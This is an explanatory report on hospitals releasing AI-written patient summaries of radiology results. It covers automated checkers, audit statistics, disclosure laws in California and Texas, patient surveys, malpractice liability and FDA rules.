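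Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, compared several models with seven physicians on a test set of 40 chart summaries. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an agreement score of 0.818 with the physicians, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the scorecard's original study, the physicians' agreement with each other was 0.867. The model took 22 seconds per summary and cost about 5 cents, whereas a physician took about 10 minutes.

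Checking 300,000 summaries a year at 5 cents each would cost $15,000, far less than employing three full-time radiologists. The actual cost would probably be lower, because a radiology report is much shorter than a patient's chart.

The agreement figure comes from running the model seven times on each summary and comparing its median scores with the physicians' medians. A hospital that ran it only once per summary would probably get less consistent grades. The model's scores also tended to equal the physicians' or exceed them by a point, so a summary that physicians would have failed could pass unless the hospital set a higher pass mark for the model.

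Choosing a different model means testing the instructions again. *Artificial Authority*, a review of language-model judges in healthcare, reports that o3-mini did best when given five example gradings, while GPT-4o did worse with examples.

A hospital couldn't use the tool on explanations for patients without adapting it. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) explains that physicians graded the summaries from the viewpoint of a clinician seeing the patient for a first office visit. A good summary for that reader can say "emphysema" without explaining it. Croxford and colleagues recommend that hospitals not change the scorecard's wording, so a version for patients would need its own validation.

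### How good a checker can get

No checker can agree with two radiologists who disagree with each other, so their disagreements limit how well it can score. GPT-5 reached that limit in the Stanford stress test, where it agreed with the residents about as well as they agreed with each other. A hospital can do better by deciding in advance that a clinician will review any summary containing reassurance the radiologist didn't write.

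This limit matters most for tone, emphasis and harmless-sounding additions. Two radiologists will rarely disagree about whether a summary has confused left and right, so a hospital can expect much more of its checker on sides, measurements and missing follow-up scans.

The writer and the checker may also make the same mistake. If both models misread "DD" as introducing a final diagnosis, the checker won't flag the error. Suppose a checker normally catches 80 percent of errors. If its mistakes are unrelated to the writer's, it misses about 2 of the 9 serious errors in 1,000 summaries. But if 4 of the 9 come from misreadings that both models share, it misses those 4 and about 1 of the other 5, leaving about 5 errors.

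Croxford and colleagues looked for a related problem, a model's tendency to favor its own writing, and didn't find it. GPT-4o graded its own summaries more harshly than Mixtral did. But a model that grades its own summaries harshly can still misread an abbreviation when writing a summary and misread it the same way when grading it.

Adding more copies of a model doesn't necessarily help. In one of the Wisconsin tests, two copies of o3-mini with different instructions both gave a summary the top score for organization, and a third accepted that score. Physicians gave the summary a median score of 3 out of 5, the same score a single copy had given when working alone. Using a checker from another company should reduce shared mistakes, though models trained on similar text may still misread the same phrase. Simple rules for checking numbers and left versus right are safer here because they don't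 depend on a language model's reading.

A checker given only the report and the summary can flag the sentence about harmless spots as unsupported. But it can't identify it as more dangerous for this woman than for most patients, because neither document mentions her kidney cancer.

Even a mediocre checker could improve on content routing. In the earlier example, the 710 summaries released without review contained about 3.7 serious errors. If a checker caught half of those errors and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the other summaries, clinicians would read 37 more summaries. If reviewers were as accurate as before, the number of serious errors reaching patients would fall from 5.4 to 4.2.

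### Auditing after release

In auditing, patients receive the summaries before a clinician checks any of them. Each week the software picks a fixed share of the released summaries at random, and a clinician compares each one with its source report. If clinicians find too many serious errors, the hospital switches the system off.

A clean audit is less conclusive than it sounds. If a share p of all summaries contain a serious error, the chance that n random summaries contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the highest error rate that could still plausibly produce a clean audit:

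(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If auditors read 3,000 summaries and find no serious error, the hospital can be 95 percent confident, by the statistical rule of three, that the true rate is below about 0.1 percent. A department with 300,000 reports a year could still have nearly 300 serious errors annually.

The rule assumes that auditors notice every serious error. If they notice only two in three, the 3,000 summaries count as 2,000, and the limit rises to 0.15 percent. If they notice only one in three, it rises to 0.3 percent. Auditors therefore need more time per summary than someone clearing an inbox would spend, and perhaps should be tested with planted errors.

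Most hospitals should expect an audit to find some serious errors. At the pooled rate of 0.9 percent, 3,000 summaries would contain about 27. A hospital that accepts that rate needs a threshold for judging when the rate has risen.

Suppose the department audits 1 percent of its summaries, or 250 a month. At two minutes each, this takes a little over eight hours. Auditors who catch every serious error would find two or three in a typical month. If the department switches the system off whenever they find seven or more in a month, it will do so by chance alone about once in ten years. If a software update raises the error rate to 4 percent, the auditors should find about ten, with about an 87 percent chance of finding at least seven within a month.

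By the end of that month, however, the department would have released 25,000 summaries, about 1,000 of them seriously wrong. It could react much faster by auditing more heavily after every update. If it checked 250 of the first 2,500 summaries, it would have a result after about two working days, by which time around 100 patients would have received a seriously wrong summary. A long record of good audits with the old model is weak evidence about the new one, so the department would have to restart its count.

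Switching the system off doesn't correct faulty summaries patients have already read, so the hospital would still have to find and contact those patients. If a single error has led someone to miss urgent treatment, it also makes sense to switch the system off at once, whatever the monthly count.

An audit can also test the routing rule. If auditors find a summary of a possible cancer among those released automatically, the rule failed to flag it for review, even if the summary is correct.

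### What hospitals are known to run

No hospital appears to have described a system that uses rules to decide which AI summaries for patients go to a clinician and which are released directly. Vital's optional delay for abnormal results comes closest, but it doesn't send the summary to a clinician. UW Health runs an automated checker, but on texts for its own staff. No hospital seems to have published an error threshold for turning off patient summaries.

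Emory Healthcare already flags findings like the woman's. Epic reports that Emory's lung nodule program uses AI to find mentions of incidental nodules in radiologists' notes, and that this helped 44 patients get an earlier cancer diagnosis in less than a year. Emory uses the flags to arrange follow-up, but a hospital with similar software could use them to hold the AI summary until the ordering clinician had read it.

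## Telling patients that AI wrote the summary

California law requires a notice that AI wrote the summary unless a clinician has reviewed it. Texas law probably requires hospitals to tell patients about AI whether or not a clinician has reviewed the summary. Neither law requires hospitals to tell patients who checked a summary or how carefully.

### California's AB 3030

AB 3030 has applied since January 1, 2025, according to the *Journal of Medical Regulation*'s *State Member Board Briefs* (2025). Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health must include two things:

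- a disclaimer that generative AI produced the communication
- clear instructions for contacting a health care provider, an employee or another appropriate person

The law doesn't cover administrative messages such as bills and appointment reminders. Letters, emails and similar messages must show the disclaimer prominently at the beginning. Chats and videos must display it throughout, and audio messages must include it at the start and the end.

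The hospital can leave out both the disclaimer and the instructions if "a human licensed or certified health care provider" has read and reviewed the communication. The table shows how this exemption applies to the release designs and to two related products.

| What the patient receives | What AB 3030 requires |
|---|---|
| Summary with sign-off by either clinician | Nothing |
| Summary under direct release | Disclaimer at the top, contact instructions |
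| Summary under partial review | Nothing if a clinician reviewed it; otherwise the same as direct release |
| Answers from a chat assistant | Disclaimer on display throughout, contact instructions |
| Definitions that radiologists wrote in advance | Nothing, because generative AI didn't write them |

An automated checker can't replace the reviewer, because the law requires a human. A later audit probably doesn't qualify for the exemption either. Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024) interprets the exemption as covering only messages that a provider reviewed before they went out.

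But the reviewer doesn't have to be a doctor. Under the law, providers include other licensed health professionals, such as nurses, so a nurse who has never met the woman with the lung nodule could review her summary.

### What "reviewed" has to mean

AB 3030 gives hospitals a reason to review summaries if they expect the disclaimer to worry patients, because they can avoid it by having a licensed employee approve each one. But the law doesn't define "read and reviewed", so a quick glance may qualify for the same exemption as a careful check. At 20 seconds each, one employee could read 1,000 summaries in less than six hours without opening the source reports.

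The law mentions reading and reviewing separately, so reviewing presumably takes more than reading. A sensible minimum for an AI summary would be that a clinician compares it with the source report before release and can edit or block it. The software should record who approved the summary, when, and what they changed. Clicking "approve all" for 40 normal results wouldn't meet this standard, and neither would reading only the one sentence that an automated checker has flagged.

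Even a genuine review leaves errors in place. The physicians in the experiment by Biro and colleagues missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and under AB 3030 those drafts could have gone out without a disclaimer. Suppose reviewers miss the same share at the hospital that produces 1,000 summaries a week, 9 of them with a clinically significant error. Six patients would then receive an error with no warning that AI was involved, while under direct release all nine would receive an error, but with a warning.

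The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024), written before the bill passed, describes a compromise in which a reviewed message would have carried a label stating that AI generated it and a human reviewed it. The final law omits this label, although it would have suited the bill's purpose. The bill's author, Assembly Member Calderon, argued that patients "struggle to understand who they are communicating with". A patient who receives an AI draft under her doctor's name could easily have this problem, even if the doctor checked the draft carefully.

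### Texas and other states

Texas has had a broader rule since January 1, 2026. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) requires a provider that uses AI "in relation to health care service or treatment" to tell the patient no later than the day the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The disclosure must be conspicuous and in plain language, but it can be a link to a separate web page. The law has no exemption for text that a clinician has reviewed.

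Lawyers disagree somewhat about how broadly the Texas law applies. AGG's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* warns that it could affect virtually any AI system used in connection with care. Reed Smith calls the wording "clunky" and expects the authorities to require a notice that patients are interacting with an AI system. Reading a fixed summary may not count as interacting with one, as typing questions to a chat assistant clearly does, but a hospital would take a needless risk by relying on that distinction.

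Only the state attorney general, not patients, can sue under the Texas law. A provider has 60 days after receiving notice of a violation to fix it. If the provider doesn't, the penalty starts at $10,000 for a violation it could have fixed and $80,000 for one it couldn't.

The two states' rules have opposite weaknesses. A Texas hospital might meet its duty with a link in the forms the woman fills in before her scan. She may have forgotten the link by the time she reads her summary, and it wouldn't identify the AI-written texts in her portal. In California, the notice appears on the summary itself, but only if no clinician has reviewed the summary.

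California laws also prohibit AI systems from implying that a licensed professional is overseeing them when nobody is, according to Razmazma, Ratican and colleagues in *The New Regulatory Reality for AI in Healthcare*. The newest of these laws is AB 489, in force since January 1, 2026, according to Akerman's *New Year, New AI Rules*. A hospital that released AI-written summaries without clinician review and signed them "Your care team" could well be violating AB 489.

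Other states' recent laws mostly concern different uses of AI. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) describes duties for providers that use AI in therapy, in recording visits or in submitting insurance claims, but none for those that use it to explain test results. Colorado's revised AI law largely exempts organizations covered by HIPAA (the federal health privacy law), including most hospitals.

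A disclaimer may soon not be enough for some summaries in California. From January 1, 2027, AB 1979 will restrict the use of AI to perform clinical work independently, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that the July version of the bill allowed AI to handle communication that doesn't involve professional judgment. Rewording a radiologist's report might fit that description. Deciding what a slightly high potassium level means for a particular patient fits it less easily, and a disclaimer wouldn't change the fact that the judgment was left to AI.

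### San Diego's notice

UC San Diego Health discloses its use of AI to patients even when a physician has reviewed the text. When a physician uses one of Epic's AI drafts to reply to a portal message, the reply includes a notice that part of it was "generated automatically" and that the named physician "reviewed and edited" it.

According to *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* in Becker's Hospital Review, the health system's AI governance committee debated whether patients needed the notice. The case against it was that clinicians already use other shortcuts, such as stock phrases, without announcing them, and that mentioning AI might worry patients. The committee decided in favor of disclosure anyway, partly because patients might notice that a reply didn't sound like their doctor. If they then learned AI had been involved, they might doubt that other messages were genuine.

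The argument about style is plausible, because physicians in the San Diego trial sent longer replies when they had AI drafts. A patient used to short messages from her doctor might well wonder who wrote three polished paragraphs on emphysema.

Naming the physician tells the patient whom to ask, and it may make the physician more careful, since his name is on the claim that he reviewed the text. But the notice doesn't mention AI. "Generated automatically" could also describe a form letter, and it probably wouldn't satisfy California's AB 3030 on an unreviewed summary. "Edited" is also inaccurate when the physician finds nothing to correct, so a hospital that copies the notice for test results should have the software choose between "reviewed" and "reviewed and edited".

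### What patients say they want

Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026) surveyed 3,488 U.S. adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026. Their report, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, found that 72 percent consider it extremely or very important for a provider to tell them about its use of AI.

| Use of AI | Share who want the provider to tell them |
|---|---|
| Analyzing medical scans | 81% |
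| Explaining lab results | 80% |
| Taking notes at an appointment | 72% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 64% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% |

The question about lab results didn't mention review by a clinician, so we don't know how many of the 80 percent would want a notice on a reviewed summary. Many probably would, since 72 percent want one when AI takes notes, even though the doctor is in the room. If so, California's exemption leaves out patients who want a notice.

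Forty-six percent of the adults weren't sure whether a provider had ever used AI in their care, and only 16 percent said one had. Some of the others have presumably received AI-assisted care but either got no notice or didn't take it in.

Patients also care about oversight itself. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* reports that Americans largely don't want AI in healthcare to operate without it. Patients in the Emory study, who had used summaries that radiologists had edited, were more evenly divided. According to RT Medical, 28 percent said they would be somewhat comfortable with summaries that no physician had edited, and 26 percent said they would be very comfortable.

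Barely a quarter of the 100 patients were very comfortable, and 46 chose neither of the two favorable answers. A vendor could still present the combined 54 percent as majority support for direct release. The patients also hadn't seen any unedited summaries when they answered, and they might have felt differently if they had read the words that the radiologists removed.

Ratings of trust are harder to use. Patients in the perianal fistula study trusted AI summaries as much as the original reports, but high trust helps patients only if they have less trust in the texts that contain mistakes.

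Satisfaction scores have the same weakness. San Diego's committee had reason to wonder whether a notice would worry patients, and a hospital could measure this by adding one to a random half of its reviewed summaries. If patients who got the notice gave slightly lower ratings, that wouldn't prove the notice was a mistake. A patient who reads that AI wrote her summary, checks it against the report and finds that it names the wrong lung will be less satisfied than one who never checked.

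### Three notices for the same summary

The table shows how the woman might understand three notices placed above her original summary, which contained the unsupported sentence about harmless spots. The notices differ in how much of the summary her doctor has checked.

| Notice | What she can conclude | What she might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "AI drafted this explanation. Dr. Ortiz, who ordered your scan, compared it with the radiologist's report and approved it." | Her own doctor accepted the sentence about harmless spots | He thought about her kidney cancer when he approved it |
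| "AI wrote this explanation from your radiologist's report. No clinician has checked the explanation, and it may contain mistakes. The report is the official record. Questions? Call 555-0100." | She should believe the report if the two differ | Nobody has checked her scan either |
| "AI wrote this explanation. Dr. Ortiz checked the sentence about harmless spots, but no clinician has checked the rest. Questions? Call 555-0100." | Her doctor has approved one sentence | The rest is safe because nobody thought it needed checking |

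The first notice is the most reassuring, so it can do the most harm after a hasty review. If Dr. Ortiz approved the summary in 20 seconds, the patient will believe the sentence about harmless spots more firmly than if she knew that only a machine had written it. The second notice should probably add that a radiologist read her scan and wrote the report, because a frightened patient may think "no clinician" refers to the whole test.

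The third notice is accurate but awkward, and many patients won't know what to do with it. Dr. Ortiz could read the remaining sentences in about 15 seconds, but he would also have to compare them with the report before the hospital could use the first notice.

Hospitals with partial review can easily attach the right notice to each summary, because the software has a record of which ones it held for review. If a hospital instead put one general notice on every summary, such as "Our clinicians review some AI explanations," a patient couldn't tell whether a clinician had reviewed hers.

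A man whose chest X-ray was clear might still be uneasy to read that nobody had checked his explanation. The hospital could add that it sends explanations of routine results automatically and has a clinician check those of serious or uncertain findings. However, it could truthfully say only that it tries to do this, because with a routing rule that misses 13 of every 100 reports it should hold, some patients with serious findings would receive the notice meant for routine results.

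### Does a disclaimer change what patients do?

A disclaimer makes an unreviewed summary safer only if patients act on it. In the earlier example, 9 patients receive summaries with a serious error, and reviewers who catch a third of the errors protect 3 of them. Under direct release, a disclaimer would protect as many only if it led 3 of the 9 to discover the error before it affected their care.

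A warning that the summary "may contain mistakes" probably won't help the woman notice that it names the wrong lung or omits a follow-up scan. She would have to compare the summary with the source report, and she is reading the summary because the report is hard to understand.

The American College of Radiology's handout, *Patient-Friendly AI-Generated Summaries of Radiology Reports*, includes the main facts a notice needs: the radiologist's report is the official record, and the summary may contain a mistake. It also advises patients to talk to their provider or the radiologist if something in the summary is "unclear, confusing or worrisome".

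This advice helps when a summary frightens someone unnecessarily, but not when it falsely reassures them. "Most spots this small are harmless" is clear and comforting, so the woman has no reason to call. The handout would be more useful if it also told patients, worried or not, to check that the summary and the report agree on any recommended next step. Most people can find "follow-up CT in 6 to 12 months" in a report even if they can't understand the rest.

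Contact instructions may help patients more than the disclaimer does, provided someone answers. If the summary appears at nine on a Friday evening and the phone number is for an office that is closed until Monday, the hospital may have technically complied with AB 3030 but left the patient with no one to ask that weekend.

Repetition could weaken any notice. A patient with a chronic illness might see the same banner above 30 blood test explanations a year. If almost all of them give her no trouble, she may stop noticing the banner. A specific instruction, such as "Check the date of your next scan in the report below", would be harder to ignore than a general warning, but the software would have to choose the right one for each result.

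A hospital can test whether its notice works by randomly showing patients either a general warning or a specific instruction, then counting how many in each group open the source report, how many call about a discrepancy and how many book the recommended follow-up. If the two groups behave alike and few patients check anything, the notice informs patients but does not protect them from errors in the summary.

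In that case its main effect is to shift responsibility to the patient, whatever its legal value. The hospital has warned the woman that the text may be wrong and left her to find any errors, though she is less able to do that than anyone on its staff. The handout even refers to the patient's "responsibility to speak with their provider". She does have some responsibility for asking when she doesn't understand, but she can't reasonably be responsible for noticing that the text leaves out a scan she didn't know she needed.

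## Who is liable for an error

A second invented patient is a 58-year-old man whose chest CT shows a 9 mm lung nodule. The source report ends "Recommend follow-up CT in 3 months." He receives an AI summary that reads, "The scan found a small spot in your lung. You don't need any more tests." His doctor's office leaves patients to book their own follow-up scans, so he doesn't book one. Fourteen months later he coughs up blood, and another scan shows lung cancer that has spread to his lymph nodes.

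In the United States, a patient harmed by an error in an AI-written explanation would probably sue for negligence. The patient would have to prove a duty, a breach of that duty, causation and harm. State courts developed negligence law for mistakes by people, so applying it to an AI summary takes some guesswork.

### What he would have to prove

A patient's doctor and radiologist each owe the patient a duty, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care, even if the patient and radiologist have never met. The hospital may have no obligation to explain a scan in plain language, but once it offers an explanation, it generally has to take reasonable care because patients will rely on it. The vendor's duty is less certain because it has no direct relationship with the patient, although it sells the software knowing that patients will read the output.

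Breach means falling short of reasonable care. A wrong summary doesn't prove a breach, because careful people and well-tested software still make mistakes. In malpractice cases, expert witnesses usually tell the jury what a careful clinician would have done. They would have little settled practice to describe for AI summaries, so the patient's lawyers would probably also use the hospital's own policies and the results of its software tests.

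The judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test for breach in 1947. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 summaries a week, 9 of which contain a clinically significant error. If each review takes a minute of a clinician's time at $200 an hour, and reviewers catch a third of the errors, the hospital spends about $3,300 a week to stop 3 errors, or $1,100 each. If an injury causes an average loss of $500,000, review is worth its cost only if more than about 1 in 450 of these errors injures a patient. Hospitals don't appear to have published how often such errors injure patients.

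An automated checker is much cheaper. It would cost $250 a week, at 5 cents per summary plus an hour of a clinician's time to read what it flags. If it led to half the errors being corrected, it would be worth its cost even if only 1 in 9,000 serious errors injured a patient. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but based on these figures, a hospital would probably find it hardest to defend releasing summaries without even a cheap check for a missing follow-up scan.

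To prove causation, the man has to show that he would have had the scan if the summary had mentioned it. Portal records might help by showing that he opened the summary but not the report, and that he had kept earlier appointments. He also has to show that the scan would have changed his outcome. Suppose it would have given him an 80 percent chance of survival, and he now has a 40 percent chance. Of 100 patients like him, 60 will now die, and 40 of those 60 would have lived with the earlier scan, so if he dies, the delay was probably the cause.

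The result changes if his cancer was more dangerous from the start. If the delay lowered his chance of survival from 40 to 15 percent, then 85 of 100 such patients will die, but only 25 of those 85 would have lived without the delay. The delay probably didn't cause his death, so under the traditional rule his family would recover nothing for it. Some states allow a claim for the lost chance itself.

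The patient has clearly suffered harm, including harsher treatment and probably a shorter life. Most faulty summaries won't injure anyone. If his summary had named the wrong lung and his doctor had corrected it a week later, he would have had little to sue over. A hospital that has never faced a claim therefore can't conclude that its summaries are accurate.

### The correct report was in the portal

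The hospital's most obvious defense is that the man could have read the source report. He needed little medical knowledge to understand "follow-up CT in 3 months". In most states, a jury could assign him part of the fault and reduce his damages by that share. If the jury put his losses at $1 million and his share of the fault at 20 percent, he would receive $800,000. In many states he would receive nothing if he were mostly to blame, and in a few, nothing if he were at all to blame.

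The patient's lawyers would reply that the hospital offered the summary because patients struggle to read reports. A patient who has just read that he needs no more tests has no reason to seek another.

A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar defense in 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot had told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada pointed out that another page of its website gave the correct rule. The tribunal saw no reason why the customer should have known which part of the website was accurate, and it held the airline responsible. The ruling concerned a few hundred dollars and doesn't bind US courts, but a jury could easily reason the same way about a patient portal.

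The portal's layout would probably affect the outcome. The defense is stronger if the report appears beside the summary, with an instruction to check the recommended next step, than if the patient has to click through two menus to find the report.

The hospital might also argue that the patient's doctor received the correct report and should have made sure he had the scan. This would usually add the doctor as a defendant without relieving the hospital of liability, because two careless acts can cause the same injury. The jury could then divide the fault between them.

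### If a clinician signed off

If his doctor approved the summary, it probably reached him under the doctor's name, and a jury would likely treat the words as the doctor's own. The doctor couldn't easily blame the software for leaving out the scan, because sign-off was meant to catch such mistakes. A radiologist who approved it would be in an even more awkward position, because he had recommended the scan himself, perhaps only minutes earlier.

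The man's lawyers would ask for the software's logs, which might show that the doctor opened the report, spent a minute on the two texts and corrected a sentence. A breach would be much easier to prove if the logs showed instead that he approved the summary after four seconds, although the missing scan would be the same in both cases.

Research with mock jurors supports this to some extent, although it concerns radiologists who use AI to read images. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment in which 282 participants read about a hypothetical malpractice case. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in each version of the case, but nearly 75 percent of participants thought he had failed in his duty of care when he reviewed the scan once, compared with 53 percent when he reviewed it twice.

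A reviewer who reads the source report before opening the draft might get similar credit for diligence. But jurors may be less forgiving of an error in a summary than of a misread scan. Most of them can't judge whether a shadow on a scan looks like cancer, but they can all see that a summary left out the "3 months" in the report.

Ignoring a warning could be especially damaging for a doctor. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants judged radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, said a radiologist in this position could face more serious legal consequences than one who missed it without AI. Similarly, if an automated checker had flagged the missing scan and the doctor had approved the summary anyway,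 he would probably be worse off in court than if the hospital had no checker. Hospitals should still use checkers, because most doctors who see such a flag will presumably fix the summary.

According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, mock jurors were also more lenient when the radiologist agreed with the AI, and when the jurors learned how often the AI was wrong. Neither finding clearly helps the man's doctor. In the image-reading case, the AI gave an opinion on a difficult scan, but here it contradicted an existing written recommendation. A low error rate might explain why the doctor trusted the draft, but it would also show he knew some drafts were wrong.

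### Do clinicians take the blame for errors they can't catch?

Critics of sign-off argue that it makes clinicians take the blame for mistakes they can't realistically catch. They have a point, since the physicians in the experiment by Biro and colleagues missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. In principle the law compares a doctor with a reasonably careful colleague, so the defense could argue that most doctors would have missed the error too. But the jury would see a single summary with an obvious gap, without the hundred correct ones the doctor had read before it.

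The argument for holding the reviewing doctor liable is stronger for some errors than for others. If an explanation omits a recommended follow-up scan, the doctor can find the recommendation in the source report within seconds, and it is one of the main things a reviewer should look for. The doctor has a much better excuse for approving "Most spots this small are harmless" if the only record of the patient's earlier cancer is at another hospital.

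A doctor who approves an AI-written explanation containing an error probably wouldn't pay the damages himself, because his insurer or employer would. But an insurer that pays a malpractice claim on a doctor's behalf has to report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that hospitals check before they let a doctor practice there. Hospitals could therefore still see a settlement over one hurried approval years later.

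A doctor sued over an error in a summary he approved could try to share the blame by arguing that the hospital made careful review impossible. If it gave him 100 summaries to approve in half an hour, he had 18 seconds for each. The hospital chose that workload, so a jury could find it negligent as well. But a doctor who still works there may hesitate to make that argument, especially if the same lawyer represents both him and the hospital.

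### If nobody signed off

Under direct release, the man's case would focus on the hospital. An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work (vicarious liability), so the hospital would be liable for an employed doctor who negligently approved a bad summary. A hospital is often not liable for independent physicians, unless patients reasonably take them for hospital staff.

Vicarious liability doesn't fit an unreviewed summary well, because software isn't an employee and can't be negligent. The man would do better to argue that the hospital itself was careless, which is called corporate negligence. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court recognized that hospitals have their own duty of care to patients, and upheld a verdict against a hospital after a college football player lost part of his leg. States differ in how far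 they accept such claims.

His lawyers would want to know:

- whether the hospital tested the software on reports that recommended follow-up scans
- whether it tested the software again after the vendor changed the model
- whether patients or staff had already reported similar mistakes
- how quickly the hospital acted on those reports

Complaints about earlier errors would probably matter most to a hospital's liability. A hospital could defend the first explanation that left out a follow-up scan by showing that it had tested the software well. It would struggle to defend a fourth such error if it had known about the other three and kept using the software.

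Some hospitals may worry that an audit would create evidence against them. Many states keep certain internal quality reviews out of court, but a hospital would need to ask a lawyer whether its audit qualified. Skipping the audit is also risky, because the man could argue that any careful hospital sending thousands of explanations without review would check at least some of them for errors.

The radiologist is unlikely to be liable for a summary he never saw, since his own report was correct. The American College of Radiology tells patients in a handout that radiologists remain responsible for reading the images and for decisions about what they see, but it doesn't say they are responsible for the summary. His position would be weaker if he had helped set up the tool, or if he knew it was omitting his recommendations and told nobody. The man's lawyers might name him in the lawsuit at first,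 and he would then have to spend time getting the claim against him dismissed.

Direct release doesn't free the ordering clinician from liability. The man's doctor received the source report and had a duty to act on it, whatever the summary said. Leaving a patient with a suspicious nodule to arrange his own scan could breach that duty even if the summary had no errors.

### Are patients left with no one to hold responsible?

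Patients can still hold someone legally responsible under direct release, although some critics argue otherwise. The man could sue the hospital for how it chose and monitored the software, his doctor for failing to arrange the scan, and perhaps the vendor.

In practice, he would often have a harder case if no doctor had signed off on the explanation. A sign-off lets him point to a named doctor who approved a false sentence at a recorded time. Otherwise, he has to show what was wrong with the way the hospital chose or supervised the software, which would require internal documents and probably an expert on AI as well as one on lung cancer. The hospital might blame the vendor, and the vendor might blame the hospital's settings.

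Lawyers who take a share of the damages may accept the expense of suing over a cancer diagnosed late but refuse a case worth $50,000. Patients with smaller injuries could then have a right to sue but no affordable way to use it.

Chat assistants make proof harder still. If the man had asked a chatbot about his scan, he would need a record of its reply. Sutter Health, for example, doesn't include chat logs in its legal medical record. A hospital can keep the exact text of a fixed summary, along with the model version and the time the patient opened it. These records would help an injured patient, or the hospital if he had misremembered what he read.

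### Partial review

With partial review, if the software held the man's summary for review and his doctor approved it, the arguments are the same as for sign-off. If the software released it automatically, his lawyers would ask why a report recommending a three-month scan counted as routine.

If a hospital requires clinicians to review summaries of possible cancers, but its rule misses one and the summary is released automatically, the rule could count against the hospital. By adopting it, the hospital acknowledged that releasing these summaries without review was risky. The hospital could reply that it had tested the rule carefully and that no rule catches everything. This defense would be stronger if the hospital had measured how many reports of possible cancer the rule missed and had audited the summaries it released.

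Suppose a doctor checks only the sentence that an automated checker flagged for the phrase "small spot", and the checker missed that the explanation left out the scan. The doctor would say that he had approved only one phrase, but if the portal told the patient that their doctor had reviewed the explanation, a jury might hold the doctor responsible for all of it. The hospital should record exactly what it asked the doctor to check.

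### The vendor

The man could sue the vendor for negligence, for example if it had released an update without testing whether summaries still included follow-up recommendations. He could also claim that the software was a defective product, and for some kinds of defect he wouldn't have to prove that the vendor had been careless.

US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead in May 2025. The decision suggests that such claims can survive, but a medical software vendor would still argue that a language model's occasional mistakes don't make it defective.

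In many states, drug and device makers can meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor instead. A vendor could try to extend this rule to AI-written summaries that a doctor approves. It would lack this defense when the software sends summaries straight to patients, because no doctor is there to receive the warning.

### Contracts, insurance and disclaimers

The hospital and vendor can decide by contract which of them ultimately pays. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims. How much protection this gives depends on the clause's limits. If the man wins $1 million from the hospital, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees of $200,000, the hospital must cover the remaining $800,000.

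A contract may also require a clinician to review every summary. A hospital that switches to direct release under such a contract could lose the indemnity altogether, so it needs to read the terms first. The contract generally can't take away the man's right to sue either company, because he isn't a party to it.

*FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), by the health care law firm Hall Render, advises companies to review their third-party model agreements for audit rights, notice of updates and incident response. For summaries, notice of updates is probably the most useful, because a hospital that doesn't know a model has changed can't test the new version before patients read its output.

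Insurance may not cover every way of releasing AI-written summaries. Malpractice policies cover clinicians' professional services, and an insurer could argue that a summary no clinician wrote or read isn't a professional service. The claim might then fall under the hospital's general or technology policy, unless that policy excludes AI. Before launch, the hospital should ask its insurers in writing whether they cover both approved and unreviewed summaries. Doctors should ask whether their own policies cover summaries they approve for a colleague's patients.

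A disclaimer is unlikely to defeat the man's claim. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a form in which a patient had given up his right to sue a hospital for negligence as a condition of admission. A patient who sees a banner stating that a summary "may contain mistakes" hasn't even agreed to give up that right.

But a good notice could reduce the damages. If the summary had told the man to check the report for a recommended scan and he hadn't, a jury might assign him more of the fault. A hospital that left out a notice required by AB 3030 couldn't make that argument and would also look careless.

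### Where FDA's rules leave AI summaries

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. If a summary tool is a device, its maker may have to give the FDA evidence that the tool is safe and effective before selling it. A breach of the device rules could support the man's case, although compliance wouldn't necessarily defeat it.

Congress excluded some software from the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act. One exclusion covers decision support for health professionals. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency revised on January 29, the software has to meet four conditions:

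- It doesn't process medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as a radiology report or a potassium result.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that he or she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

A tool that drafts summaries for a clinician to sign off could plausibly meet all four criteria, because it reads only the report and the clinician can check the draft against that report. One of the FDA's examples of excluded software is a tool that helps a professional assemble a patient's discharge papers, including follow-up instructions.

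The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on certain software that drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings, including a specific diagnostic recommendation, for the radiology report, if a professional reviews, revises and finalizes the draft. That example concerns the official report, but an AI-written explanation that a clinician signs off on is similar. The exception does not apply if the software analyzes the image itself.

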